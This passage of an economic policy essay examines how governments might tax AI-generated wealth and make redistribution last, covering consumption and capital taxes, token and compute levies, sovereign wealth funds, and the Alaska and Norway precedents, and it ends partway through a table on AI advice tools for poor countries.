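1. They assume that $50 is the ordinary return on new investment, just enough to cover the cost of the money. The Congressional Budget Office expects the tax on such returns to be around 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent, which comes to $5.
2. The other $50 comes from existing assets and from profits above the ordinary return. The company pays 21 percent corporate tax. Its owners pay an effective 9 percent on what remains, because they can put off capital gains tax until they sell, and their heirs never pay it on gains made before the inheritance. Together these taxes take 28 percent, or $14.
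3. That makes $19. They cut it to $15 to allow for evasion.

The half-and-half split is a guess. By the same method, the rate would be about 8 percent if all of AI's profits were ordinary returns and about 22 percent if none were.

Congress could raise more money without creating a new tax. One proposal that Dynan and colleagues describe would restore the top income tax rate from before 2017, return the corporate rate to its historical level and tax capital gains that now go untaxed when the owner dies. They also cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2 percent of their wealth each year from 2023 to 2025.

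ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and cut companies' spending on research. This objection is serious for taxes on ordinary returns but much weaker for taxes on economic rents, which are returns above the level needed to attract the investment. If a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent and earns 30 percent, the government can take a large part of the difference and the centre will still have been worth building.

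Rents are hard to recognise, however. Suppose ten AI start-ups each invest $100 million. Nine fail, and one ends up with $1,200 million. Investors in all ten made only $200 million on $1,000 million, though the winner alone looks as if it made an enormous excess profit. If the government takes half of the winner's $1,100 million profit, the ten together lose $350 million, and investors will not back the next ten. The government could avoid this by also refunding half of the losers' losses, although few governments would want to pay failed AI companies. With the refunds, it would collect $550 million, pay back $450 million and keep $100 million, which is half of the ten companies' combined profit.

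Some people want a tax to slow automation as well as raise money, but a profits tax may not slow it. Suppose a firm would make $100 by automating a job and $90 by keeping the worker. A 20 percent profits tax leaves the firm $80 if it automates and $72 if it doesn't, so it still automates. A $15 charge per robot leaves it $85 if it automates and $90 if it doesn't, so it keeps the worker. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives this result in a model where taxable profit is what remains after all costs. A profits tax of that kind suits a government that wants to raise money from automation without reducing it.

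### Taxing spending instead of pay

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments should shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption as labour income shrinks. They would have governments tax AI capital directly if AI systems later use much of what the economy produces.

Their first reason is that there is a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. In their model, the ceiling depends on the labour share and on how strongly hours respond to take-home pay:

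> most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labour share)

With a responsiveness of 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, 21 percent when it is 22.9 percent, and just under 5 percent when it is 5 percent. Reaching these ceilings would take tax rates of 77, 90 and 98 percent respectively, so the practical limits are far lower.

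Their second reason is that a consumption tax also reaches wealth. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already have:

> equivalent rate on wages and existing wealth = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. The table shows how much three people can buy if savings double in value before the saver spends them.

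| | 25% tax on consumption | 20% tax on wages and existing wealth | 20% tax on capital income only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $100 and spends it now | $80 | $80 | $100 |
| Earns $100, saves it and spends it later | $160 | $160 | $180 |
| Already owns $100 and spends it now | $80 | $80 | $100 |

The first two columns are identical. Under either tax, the saver can still buy twice as much by waiting, so neither tax discourages saving. In the last column, the tax on capital income reduces what the saver gets by waiting from $200 to $180. This makes later consumption more expensive relative to consumption now, so people save less and the country ends up with fewer machines.

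The equivalence holds only if the consumption tax stays at the same rate and people expect it to. An unexpected increase taxes everyone's savings, including those of pensioners who already paid income tax on that money. But it is much easier politically than a direct tax of a fifth of people's wealth.

A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend everything they get. Korinek and Lockwood therefore combine it with an equal payment to everyone. In their model of an economy without labour, an extremely high consumption tax would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. They don't recommend a tax that high, because in practice people would evade it, trade on the black market or make things at home. When those problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax ordinary returns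 on capital.

Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require only a moderately high rate of 37.5 percent, since those taxes raise about a quarter of GDP and consumption is about two-thirds of income. The United States has no VAT, so it would have to build the system first. Dynan and colleagues mention a VAT that exempts a moderate amount of consumption per person, so that it falls mainly on people with a lot of capital.

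### When people no longer consume the output

A consumption tax raises money only from output that people consume. A VAT refunds the tax that businesses pay on their purchases, so data centres and chips bring in no revenue until someone buys the services they produce. If a country's consumption falls from 80 to 50 percent of GDP because companies reinvest more, a 10 percent consumption tax raises 5 percent of GDP instead of 8.

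Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is an extreme version of this. A few owners might have all they want and reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems might pursue goals of their own. Most people would then get almost nothing from the growth unless the government taxed AI capital itself, including its ordinary returns.

They compare setting the tax rate to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. Faster growth in AI capital makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and less in need of the money. In that model the two effects cancel out, so the growth rate doesn't change the best tax rate. If people are more reluctant to postpone consumption, the second effect is stronger, which raises the best rate. With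 standard values and AI capital growing 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

Suppose this capital is worth $1,000 billion at the start.

| Tax rate | First year's revenue | Growth of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $48 billion | 15% a year |
| 11% | $132 billion | 7% a year |

The lower rate takes about 14 years to start raising more per year than the higher rate, so people who are poor today have good reason to prefer the higher one.

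Existing corporate taxes could be adapted into a harvesting tax, but they would have to start taxing ordinary returns. They now roughly exempt those returns by letting companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. A harvesting tax would also require a government strong enough to tax the owners of nearly everything, and whether one would exist is much less certain than the algebra behind the tax.

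It would be time to prepare for this stage if consumption fell steadily as a share of GDP for many years and the investment boom never led to more goods for people to buy.

### Taxes on chips, tokens, land and energy

Many proposals would tax AI more directly. A compute tax would fall on the chips and data centres that AI runs on, and a token tax on AI's output, which companies measure in tokens, or pieces of words. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces these ideas partly to earlier proposals for a robot tax, which sceptics thought would be hard to define, administer and justify. It is not obvious, for example, why a warehouse robot should be taxed if a dishwasher isn't, since both automate work.

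For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax what consumers buy and exempt what businesses use. A hospital taxed on the AI that reads its scans might return to a slower method that costs the country more. A tax on the AI tokens in a family's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, which an existing VAT can collect. Korinek and Lockwood would keep compute and robot taxes mainly for the second stage.

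Growiec and colleagues compare the taxes by how much each would reduce inequality if the government paid out the money as a basic income.

| Tax | While some essential work needs people | Once AI does all essential work |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including chips and robots | Reduces income inequality | Reduces income inequality |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Land or energy | Reduces it less, or less reliably | Reduces it less, or less reliably |
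| Consumption | Reduces it less | Reduces it less |
| AI services (a token tax) | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |

(Shared ownership of capital ranks highest of all, because it changes who owns the capital as well as who gets the income.)

A token tax, which is a tax on AI services, could initially reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But its revenue would eventually shrink relative to the economy if, as one framework predicts, AI software's share of national income falls towards zero. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of GDP on AI services, and a 10 percent tax raises 0.5 percent of GDP. If prices then fall by 90 percent and use grows fivefold, spending and revenue both halve. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem, but it would make up more and more of the price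 and discourage use. AI companies could also avoid a percentage tax by setting artificially low prices for AI services.

Permits would work much like a capital tax. Under a proposal that Growiec and colleagues review, governments would cap the number of chips and robots and auction the right to build them. Companies would pay before they built anything, which makes evasion harder. But a cap limits how much the economy can produce, and that would hurt the poorest too if it kept goods expensive.

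Land is the textbook example of a good tax base because nobody can move it abroad and its owners can't respond to a tax by supplying less. But the base is small. If natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, taking half of that would raise only 2.5 percent of GDP. Assessors also have to separate the value of the land from the value of the buildings on it. Governments could also tax electricity use, which is easy to measure, and this would encourage more efficient chips. But poor households spend an unusually large share of their budgets on energy, so a tax on all electricity would hurt them unless they got the money back.

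Korinek and Lockwood agree with Growiec and colleagues on taxing AI capital if its owners or the machines absorb most of what it produces. They disagree about the long period before that. Even in an economy where AI does all the work but people consume the results, Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption, while Growiec and colleagues would tax capital.

Most of this disagreement comes from what each model includes. Korinek and Lockwood ask how much each tax would reduce output, and in their model a capital tax makes people save less. Growiec and colleagues look mainly at inequality and largely take the growth of capital as given. They rank consumption taxes lower because these also fall on wages and on what people buy with the basic income.

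A capital tax raises money sooner than a consumption tax, an advantage that Korinek and Lockwood's model understates. An owner who earns $10 million this year and spends $1 million pays consumption tax on only the $1 million. The government collects the rest of the tax when the owner or an heir spends the remaining money, perhaps decades later. That later payment will be larger because the savings will have grown, but the government would have to borrow to help families who need money this year.

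### If capital leaves

The strongest practical objection to taxing capital is that its owners can move it abroad, or move the profits there on paper. A country that raises its tax on profits from 20 to 30 percent will collect less revenue if more than a third of those profits leave.

In an early study, *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) divided the world into 17 regions and assumed that automation would speed up tenfold, raising capital's share of US income from about 34 to 60 percent by 2060. They then simulated giving every American adult $5,000 a year on top of existing benefits, and compared ways of paying for it.

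When a VAT or a higher income tax on top earners paid for redistribution, the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans were considerably better off, and GDP was 2 or 3 percent lower by 2050. This group did best with the income tax, because part of the VAT fell on them. When the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund redistribution, AI-using companies left, the tax base shrank and every group was worse off.

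Benzell and Ye publish no figures for the corporate-tax case, so it is hard to say how large the damage was. The result also depends on assuming that companies can move easily and that other countries don't raise their taxes too. A completed data centre can't move, and sites with enough electricity are scarce, so some AI capital may be less mobile than the model assumes. Benzell and Ye note that international coordination would make the corporate tax more attractive. By early 2024, more than 140 countries had committed to a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but it does little if the countries where AI companies are based don't apply it.

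Later work has looked for taxes that don't depend on where the machines are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates AI companies moving their computing abroad until only 20 percent remains in the country that taxes them. A digital levy still raises about 3.7 percent of output, and a withholding tax about 3.9 percent, even though the corporate tax base is zero throughout. An American tax on each token, by contrast, would give Britain no revenue from the AI services that British people consume.

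Revenue stays steady largely because of the design, since moving a server does not move the customers. A levy can still shrink its own base in other ways. In a separate test, raising the levy reduces the supply of AI, and revenue falls increasingly short of what a fixed base would yield. Companies will probably also pass much of the levy on to their customers, which makes it a kind of consumption tax. A country that can't stop capital from leaving may therefore end up near Korinek and Lockwood's first stage even without choosing to.

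### Raising 5 percent of GDP in two ways

An invented country with five households, each representing a fifth of the population, can illustrate who would pay. Its GDP is $480,000, its capital income is $240,000, and its consumption is $320,000. The government raises $24,000, or 5 percent of GDP, close to the transfer in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case. It can do this with a 7.5 percent tax on all consumption, which sellers add to their prices, or a 10 percent tax on all capital income. Either way, it pays each household $4,800.

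| Household | Consumption | Capital income | Consumption tax paid | Capital tax paid | Net result, consumption tax | Net result, capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $20,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $0 | +$3,300 | +$4,800 |
| Second | $36,000 | $4,000 | $2,700 | $400 | +$2,100 | +$4,400 |
| Middle | $52,000 | $10,000 | $3,900 | $1,000 | +$900 | +$3,800 |
| Fourth | $72,000 | $26,000 | $5,400 | $2,600 | −$600 | +$2,200 |
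| Richest | $140,000 | $200,000 | $10,500 | $20,000 | −$5,700 | −$15,200 |

The richest household pays 44 percent of the consumption tax and 83 percent of the capital tax. The difference is smaller over a lifetime, because the household will later spend some of its savings and pay consumption tax on that spending.

For the poorest household, who receives the money matters more than which tax raises it. If the government gave the whole $24,000 to the poorest fifth, that household would gain $22,500 with the consumption tax and $24,000 with the capital tax. If the government used the money to pay off debt instead, the consumption tax would leave the household $1,500 worse off. A rise in VAT with no matching rise in benefits would therefore be a clear sign that the plan was leaving the poorest worse off.

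Raising an extra 5 percent of GDP from either tax alone would require a big increase. The average OECD country collects 6.8 percent of GDP in VAT and 3.8 percent in corporate tax, so VAT revenue would have to rise by nearly three-quarters, or corporate tax revenue would have to more than double.

With equal payments, the capital tax remains better for the poorest household until about 31 percent of the taxed income is lost to capital flight, evasion or lower investment. At that point the tax raises only $16,500, and each household's payment drops to $3,300. For households that depend on wages, the break-even percentage is lower if departing companies take jobs with them.

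## Making redistribution last

Congress can repeal even a well-designed tax. If the owners of AI receive most of a country's income, they will gain more from a repeal than today's rich would, and they will have more money to spend on getting one. A plan to keep the poorest gaining for decades therefore needs a reason why the owners would keep paying the tax.

### Why the owners might stop paying

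*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn money for them and can threaten their power. A state funded by taxes on wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so some social spending pays for itself. For example, if a training course costs the state $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year for 20 years, a 25 percent tax rate returns $15,000 to the state. If AI does the work instead, the state gets nothing back and has no financial reason to fund the course.

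*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to the state's own staff. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A government that used AI for this work would depend less on public cooperation and could stop protests earlier. Redistribution might add to the danger, because when most people live on state payments, the state has economic leverage over them and they have little in return.

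*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted. If AI badly damaged the institutions its developers rely on, progress could stall, and employers would need people for longer.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) also gives reason to worry about whether redistribution would last. It explains why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In its model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. The rich can promise transfers, but nothing makes them keep the promise once the threat has passed.

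Suppose the rich can afford to pay each poor person $10,000 a year, and a revolution would be worth $6,000 a year to each poor person. The rich will pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in four, a promise to pay is worth about $2,500 a year on average. The poor would rather revolt, so the rich have to give them the vote, which secures the $10,000 every year. If a revolution is possible in four years out of five, the promise is worth about $8,000 a year, and the rich can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state while Britain extended the vote.

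The British figures fit the theory. Parliament extended the vote in 1867 and 1884. In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient for income rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. But growth in the number of skilled workers also reduced inequality, and the First World War accounts for part of the rise in taxes.

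If AI-run police made revolution impossible, the model implies that people without a vote would get neither transfers nor the vote. People who already have the vote are safe in the model only because it assumes that nobody can take it away. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by the same two economists, points out that the taxes poor voters impose give the rich a reason to oppose democracy. Their later book, which Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, lists strikes among the threats that force elites to make concessions, but a strike gives workers no leverage over an employer who doesn't need them.

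### Votes, fear of unrest and cheap generosity

People who do no paid work can still vote, and in a democracy that may be enough to keep redistribution going. American pensioners do little paid work, yet they get far more from the state than working-age adults without children or a disability. Pensioners are a special case, though, because workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Dynan and colleagues add that Social Security and Medicare have unusual political protection because people think of them as earned. Large cuts in payroll taxes, which Tabarrok suggests as a way to help workers, would weaken that protection.

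Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but this reason disappears once machines do the work. People also tend to see unequal income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than unequal pay.

They then consider the worry that people who lose their economic power will lose their political power too. They answer that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. This is not very reassuring, because citizens who bargain by threatening sabotage put everyone at risk, including the poorest, and a government with good surveillance would try to disarm them first.

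In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". But he also fears that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most people, and his warning gives billionaires a reason to act only while the public can still impose such a tax. He points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of US GDP, and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, is already a larger share.

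Generosity would also cost the owners less. In Tabarrok's techno-optimist case, they could pay for a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP and still have almost four times the income they would have had without AI. The Intelligence Curse argues that because countries compete, a state that spends its AI taxes on a basic income could fall behind others. The gap would grow slowly. If redistribution lowered growth from 10 to 9.5 percent a year, the economy would be about 4.5 percent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Most countries could accept that, but a government in an arms race might not.

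### What happened in oil states and the United States

Oil states are the nearest precedent, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the oil wealth to itself.

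Generosity was equally cheap in both countries, so cost cannot explain the difference. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and Eibl and Hertog argue that they expanded public services out of fear, hoping to win over its potential supporters. Across many countries, oil states that faced such a movement had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country.

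This evidence supports Amodei's warning, but only where an organised opposition can exist. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that rulers with AI surveillance and drones could defeat nearly any threat and return to repression after a period of generosity. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful that generosity would last, because cutting a welfare programme gives opponents something to rally around. Even so, Gulf governments have been trying to cut back. During fiscal reforms across the region, *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) surveyed people in Qatar about which subsidies and public spending mattered most to them.

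A small payment might be worse than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people are the most effective at preventing it.

Autocracies may be a poor guide to what elected governments would do. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Rich democracies facing AI would be more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its state revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to staff its army and civil service.

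The American record partly supports both sides. Dynan and colleagues find no trend in federal revenue relative to GDP over the past six decades. Union membership fell from more than a quarter of workers to about a tenth over the same period, so a large loss of bargaining power did not shrink the government's share. But that share did not grow either, even though incomes became much more unequal. If the share stayed constant while GDP doubled, federal revenue would also double after inflation, but the government could spend an extra 5 percent of GDP on the poorest only if it let spending on other programmes grow more slowly than GDP.

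In July 2025 Congress passed a law that cut benefits while the economy was growing and still needed workers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034. It also estimated that the poorest tenth of households would lose about $1,200 a year, or 3.1 percent of their income, mainly because of cuts to Medicaid and food aid. The richest tenth would gain about $13,600 a year, mainly from lower taxes.

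These cuts, which AI did not cause, show that the right to vote may not protect poor people's benefits even in normal times. From January 2027 the law also requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, so a person who can't find a job because of AI could lose health cover too.

On this record, established democracies would probably keep redistributing a fairly steady share of national income for some time after AI reduced the need for workers. There is much less reason to expect them to raise that share by several percent of GDP, or to spend the increase on the poorest.

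### Giving people a share of the machines

One answer is to spread ownership before the owners become too powerful. Huang and Manning call this predistribution in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone assets that earn an income. They argue that a basic income introduced only after labour markets have collapsed would leave recipients with little bargaining power to keep it.

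Dynan and colleagues expect public ownership to be harder to reverse than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can lower a tax rate, but selling the public's shares would meet more legal and political resistance. People may also see a dividend as their own income. When a company avoids tax, it has more left for its shareholders, who would include the public.

Shared ownership can take several forms, each with its own weakness.

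| | Where the money comes from | Can people sell their stake? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | Resource income, taxes, borrowing or company shares | No, because the state owns the fund | Politicians spend the payout on other things or steer the investments |
| Personal claims on a state fund | The same sources | Usually not | The government changes the terms |
| Personal accounts that hold shares | Taxes, gifts, savings or company shares | Yes, perhaps only after a certain age | Poor holders sell early, or choose bad investments |
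| Windfall clause | A company's own future profits | No | The company rewrites or evades its promise |

A government that borrows to buy shares risks taxpayers' money. It could instead require companies to hand over new shares. Dynan and colleagues describe one plan for a one-time payment in shares by companies that make generative AI, and another that would cover all firms. The first would need a legal definition of an AI company, which would be hard to write. A fund that bought only listed shares would avoid that problem but could miss much of the gain, because privately held firms own a growing part of US corporate capital. Trammell and Patel report that it has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

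Politicians can misuse a fund without stealing from it. If managers choose individual companies, a government can press them to favour its allies. An index fund is harder to abuse, although a later government could change the fund's rules. A state that owns a fifth of the AI industry also has a reason to regulate the industry lightly.

The right to sell shares creates a dilemma for the poorest. A tenant with $25,000 in shares that pay $1,000 a year might sell them to clear rent arrears. The tenant would then lose the income, and the buyer would probably be richer. If the law banned the sale, the tenant would keep the income but might lose the home. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people sold theirs quickly for very little. Dynan and colleagues mention a compromise in which people could cash in part of their stake after specified life events.

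Even a stake that nobody sells can dwindle. Suppose the public owns 20 percent of a country's capital, which earns 10 percent a year. If the public's fund pays out everything it earns while private owners reinvest half, the public's share falls to about 5.5 percent after 30 years. To keep its 20 percent, the fund has to reinvest half as well:

> highest payout rate that keeps the public's share = return − growth rate of private capital

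Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Suppose it promises 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output, a threshold of roughly $1.2 trillion a year. If it earned $2.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $200 billion, or about $590 for each American if all of it went to them. The promise costs almost nothing to make now, because few companies expect to earn that much. But the company would have the most to gain from escaping the promise once it applied.

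OpenAI's history shows how this can happen. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. The company removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the shares. The nonprofit now has a claim on moderate profits too, but it would get far less of the extreme profits the cap was designed for.

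Amodei writes that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, but donors choose which causes to fund, so poor households can't count on receiving money from private pledges.

### How large a fund would have to be

The size of fund that a country needs follows from a simple formula:

> fund = yearly payment × number of recipients ÷ payout rate

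The next table applies it to the United States, with 340 million people. A payout rate of 4 percent would let a fund that earned 10 percent a year keep pace with private capital growing at 6 percent.

| Yearly payment | Recipients | Fund at a 3% payout | Fund at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Everyone | $11.3 trillion | $8.5 trillion |
| $15,000 | Everyone | $170 trillion | $128 trillion |
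| $15,000 | The poorest tenth | $17 trillion | $12.8 trillion |

To pay everyone $15,000 at the 4 percent rate, the fund would need about 70 percent of American household wealth, which totaled around $180 trillion in late 2025. If that wealth grew by 10 percent a year for a decade, the same fund would need only 27 percent of it. A fund for the poorest tenth is much more feasible, but it would need a means test, and voters who received nothing might be less willing to defend it.

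Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes Altman's earlier idea for filling such a fund, a 2.5 percent tax on companies above a certain valuation, which they could pay in shares. If companies worth $60 trillion in total issued 2.5 percent more shares each year and gave them to the fund, it would own about 22 percent of them after ten years. That stake would be worth $13 trillion if the companies' total value stayed the same, which is enough for the poorest tenth. But if a company earns 8 percent of its value each year, the tax would take almost a third of its owners' return, so some owners would invest less or move their capital abroad.

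### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution requires part of Alaska's mineral income to go into the fund and bars lawmakers from spending the principal. The fund held about $85 billion in late 2025, or roughly $115,000 for each resident.

Alaska's constitution does not protect the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the payment fell to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers could set the amount annually, regardless of the formula in state law. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022 but fell to $1,000 in 2025, its lowest ever after inflation. The formula would have given about $3,800 that year. Most of what the state takes out of the fund now pays for public services.

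The missing $2,800 is 14 percent of a $20,000 annual income and 1.4 percent of a $200,000 one. Alaska has no state income tax, so it balanced its budget in a way that cost the poorest Alaskans the largest share of their income.

Norway puts its state oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Huang and Manning note that Norway taxes oil at 78 percent, which it can do partly because companies can't move an oilfield. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner (more than $2 trillion), or roughly $375,000 for each Norwegian. Governments aim to spend about 3 percent of it a year, or about $11,000 a person. That money goes into the national budget alongside ordinary taxes rather than directly to Norwegians.

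Norway's fund has kept growing through many changes of government, while Alaska's dividend shrank even though every resident could see the loss. So sending people a personal cheque doesn't guarantee that a scheme will last. Norway had other taxes to fall back on and was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, which probably helped it more. A country that gave up most of its other taxes and relied on an AI fund would be closer to Alaska's position.

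### What companies and governments had proposed by late 2026

Governments had enacted little. The American law that cut Medicaid in 2025 also created investment accounts, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and children can't withdraw it before they turn 18. If it grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 by then, enough to pay roughly $100 a year. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so a rich child's account could hold more than $140,000 by 18. The federal government also acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for grants it had already promised, but citizens receive no dividend from the stake.

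Anthropic wants to build on the children's accounts. Its June 2026 framework sorts policies by how high unemployment rises:

- At about 5 percent, it would make the accounts permanent and extend them to young adults and to workers in exposed jobs, with a path to covering all working-age adults. AI companies could contribute shares, and people could withdraw money for retraining or moving.
- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and pay for the basic needs of people who had exhausted it. It would also support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they bound every firm.
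- Above historical peaks, it lists a basic income, AI wealth funds and new taxes as candidates, but it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

Anthropic is right that accounts must start early, because they need decades to grow. But its plan leaves the largest transfers undecided until unemployment is worse than ever before. Huang and Manning fear that by then the owners may already be strong enough to refuse the transfers.

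In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and faster safety-net programmes, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The plan also includes higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay, according to The Decoder. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Noema reports that the proposal does not specify where the money would come from. A June update to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) mentioned more than 400 responses and a review of possible grant recipients, but did not mention committing any of OpenAI's own shares.

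Dynan and colleagues suggest a way around the timing problem. Congress could start a small fund now, or pass a law requiring the government to begin buying stock if capital's share of national income rises above a set level. A future Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, and the government would not need to win a new vote when the owners were strongest.

Voters may prefer jobs to any of these payments. In the American survey that found more support for guaranteed public jobs than for a universal cash payment, 67 percent also thought it would be mostly bad if most people had no traditional job. Only 6 percent wanted no general help from the government. Younger people favored jobs more strongly. Combining a dividend with public jobs in care might therefore win more defenders than a dividend alone. But these views could change. Dynan and colleagues cite German research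 in which long-unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, apparently because nobody expected them to work any more.

### Signs that the promise is weakening

The clearest sign that redistribution is failing to last is a government paying less than its own formula requires. In 2025 Alaskans received about a quarter of the dividend their state's formula would have given them. Lawmakers may have a good reason to underpay in a single year, but if they override the formula every year, it no longer protects people's payments.

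Stricter eligibility rules are easier to miss, because the average payment can hold steady while fewer people receive it. A better measure is the share of the poorest tenth who get any help. If that share fell after the Medicaid work requirement began, while jobs were becoming scarcer, the safety net would be failing the people who most needed it.

The Intelligence Curse proposes watching whether the state comes to rely on corporate taxes the way Saudi Arabia relies on oil, which supplies about 75 percent of its revenue. A rise in the corporate share of revenue is ambiguous, since it would also happen if a government succeeded in taxing AI. It becomes worrying if a handful of companies provide most of the revenue and election results no longer affect benefits.

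Companies may also weaken their promises before they cost anything, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. If capital's share of income rose for several years while governments were still discussing wealth funds, they would be missing the best time to create one.

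## The poorest people in countries that do not own the AI

An American wealth fund would pay Americans, but most of the world's poorest people live in countries that have no large AI company to tax. Most of the leading publicly traded AI companies are in the United States or China, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Poor countries also have few welfare programs to expand. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries have any social protection, according to the International Labour Organization.

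The poorest tenth of the world's people are almost exactly those whom the World Bank counts as extremely poor. Each lives on less per day than $3.00 would have bought in the United States in 2021. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that there are 811 million of them in 2026, more than half in nine economies. Our World in Data, a research site that charts the Bank's figures, reports that 43 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa are extremely poor, compared with fewer than 2 percent in South Asia. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 percent of the extremely poor will live in Sub-Saharan Africa or in places affected by conflict or state weakness.

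### Whether growth elsewhere reaches them

The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that since 1990, average consumption has risen by about 70 percent worldwide but by only 10 percent among the extremely poor, to $1.95 a day. This comparison understates how much growth helped the poor. The extremely poor group includes only people below $3.00 a day, so its average can never pass that level, and it leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who rose above it.

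Growth has mostly helped poor people when it happened where they lived. Most of the people who have escaped extreme poverty lived in Asian countries whose own economies were growing fast. Between 2019 and 2025, consumption among the poorest in Sub-Saharan Africa hardly grew, although the world economy did. Over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance (Mahler 2026, *Extreme Poverty*).

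AI may add much less growth in developing countries than in advanced ones. In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank cites, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. After ten years, the advanced economies would be about 26 percent larger than without AI, and the developing ones about 8 percent larger. The developing group includes China and India, so the gain in a country like Malawi could be smaller still.

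### Cheap advice

The most promising way for AI to help the poorest people is by providing expertise. Many poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and AI can supply some of what they know very cheaply. The price of a million tokens from a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024.

The World Bank describes several field trials. The table adds some details from the original studies of the monsoon forecasts and the business adviser.

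| Tool | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
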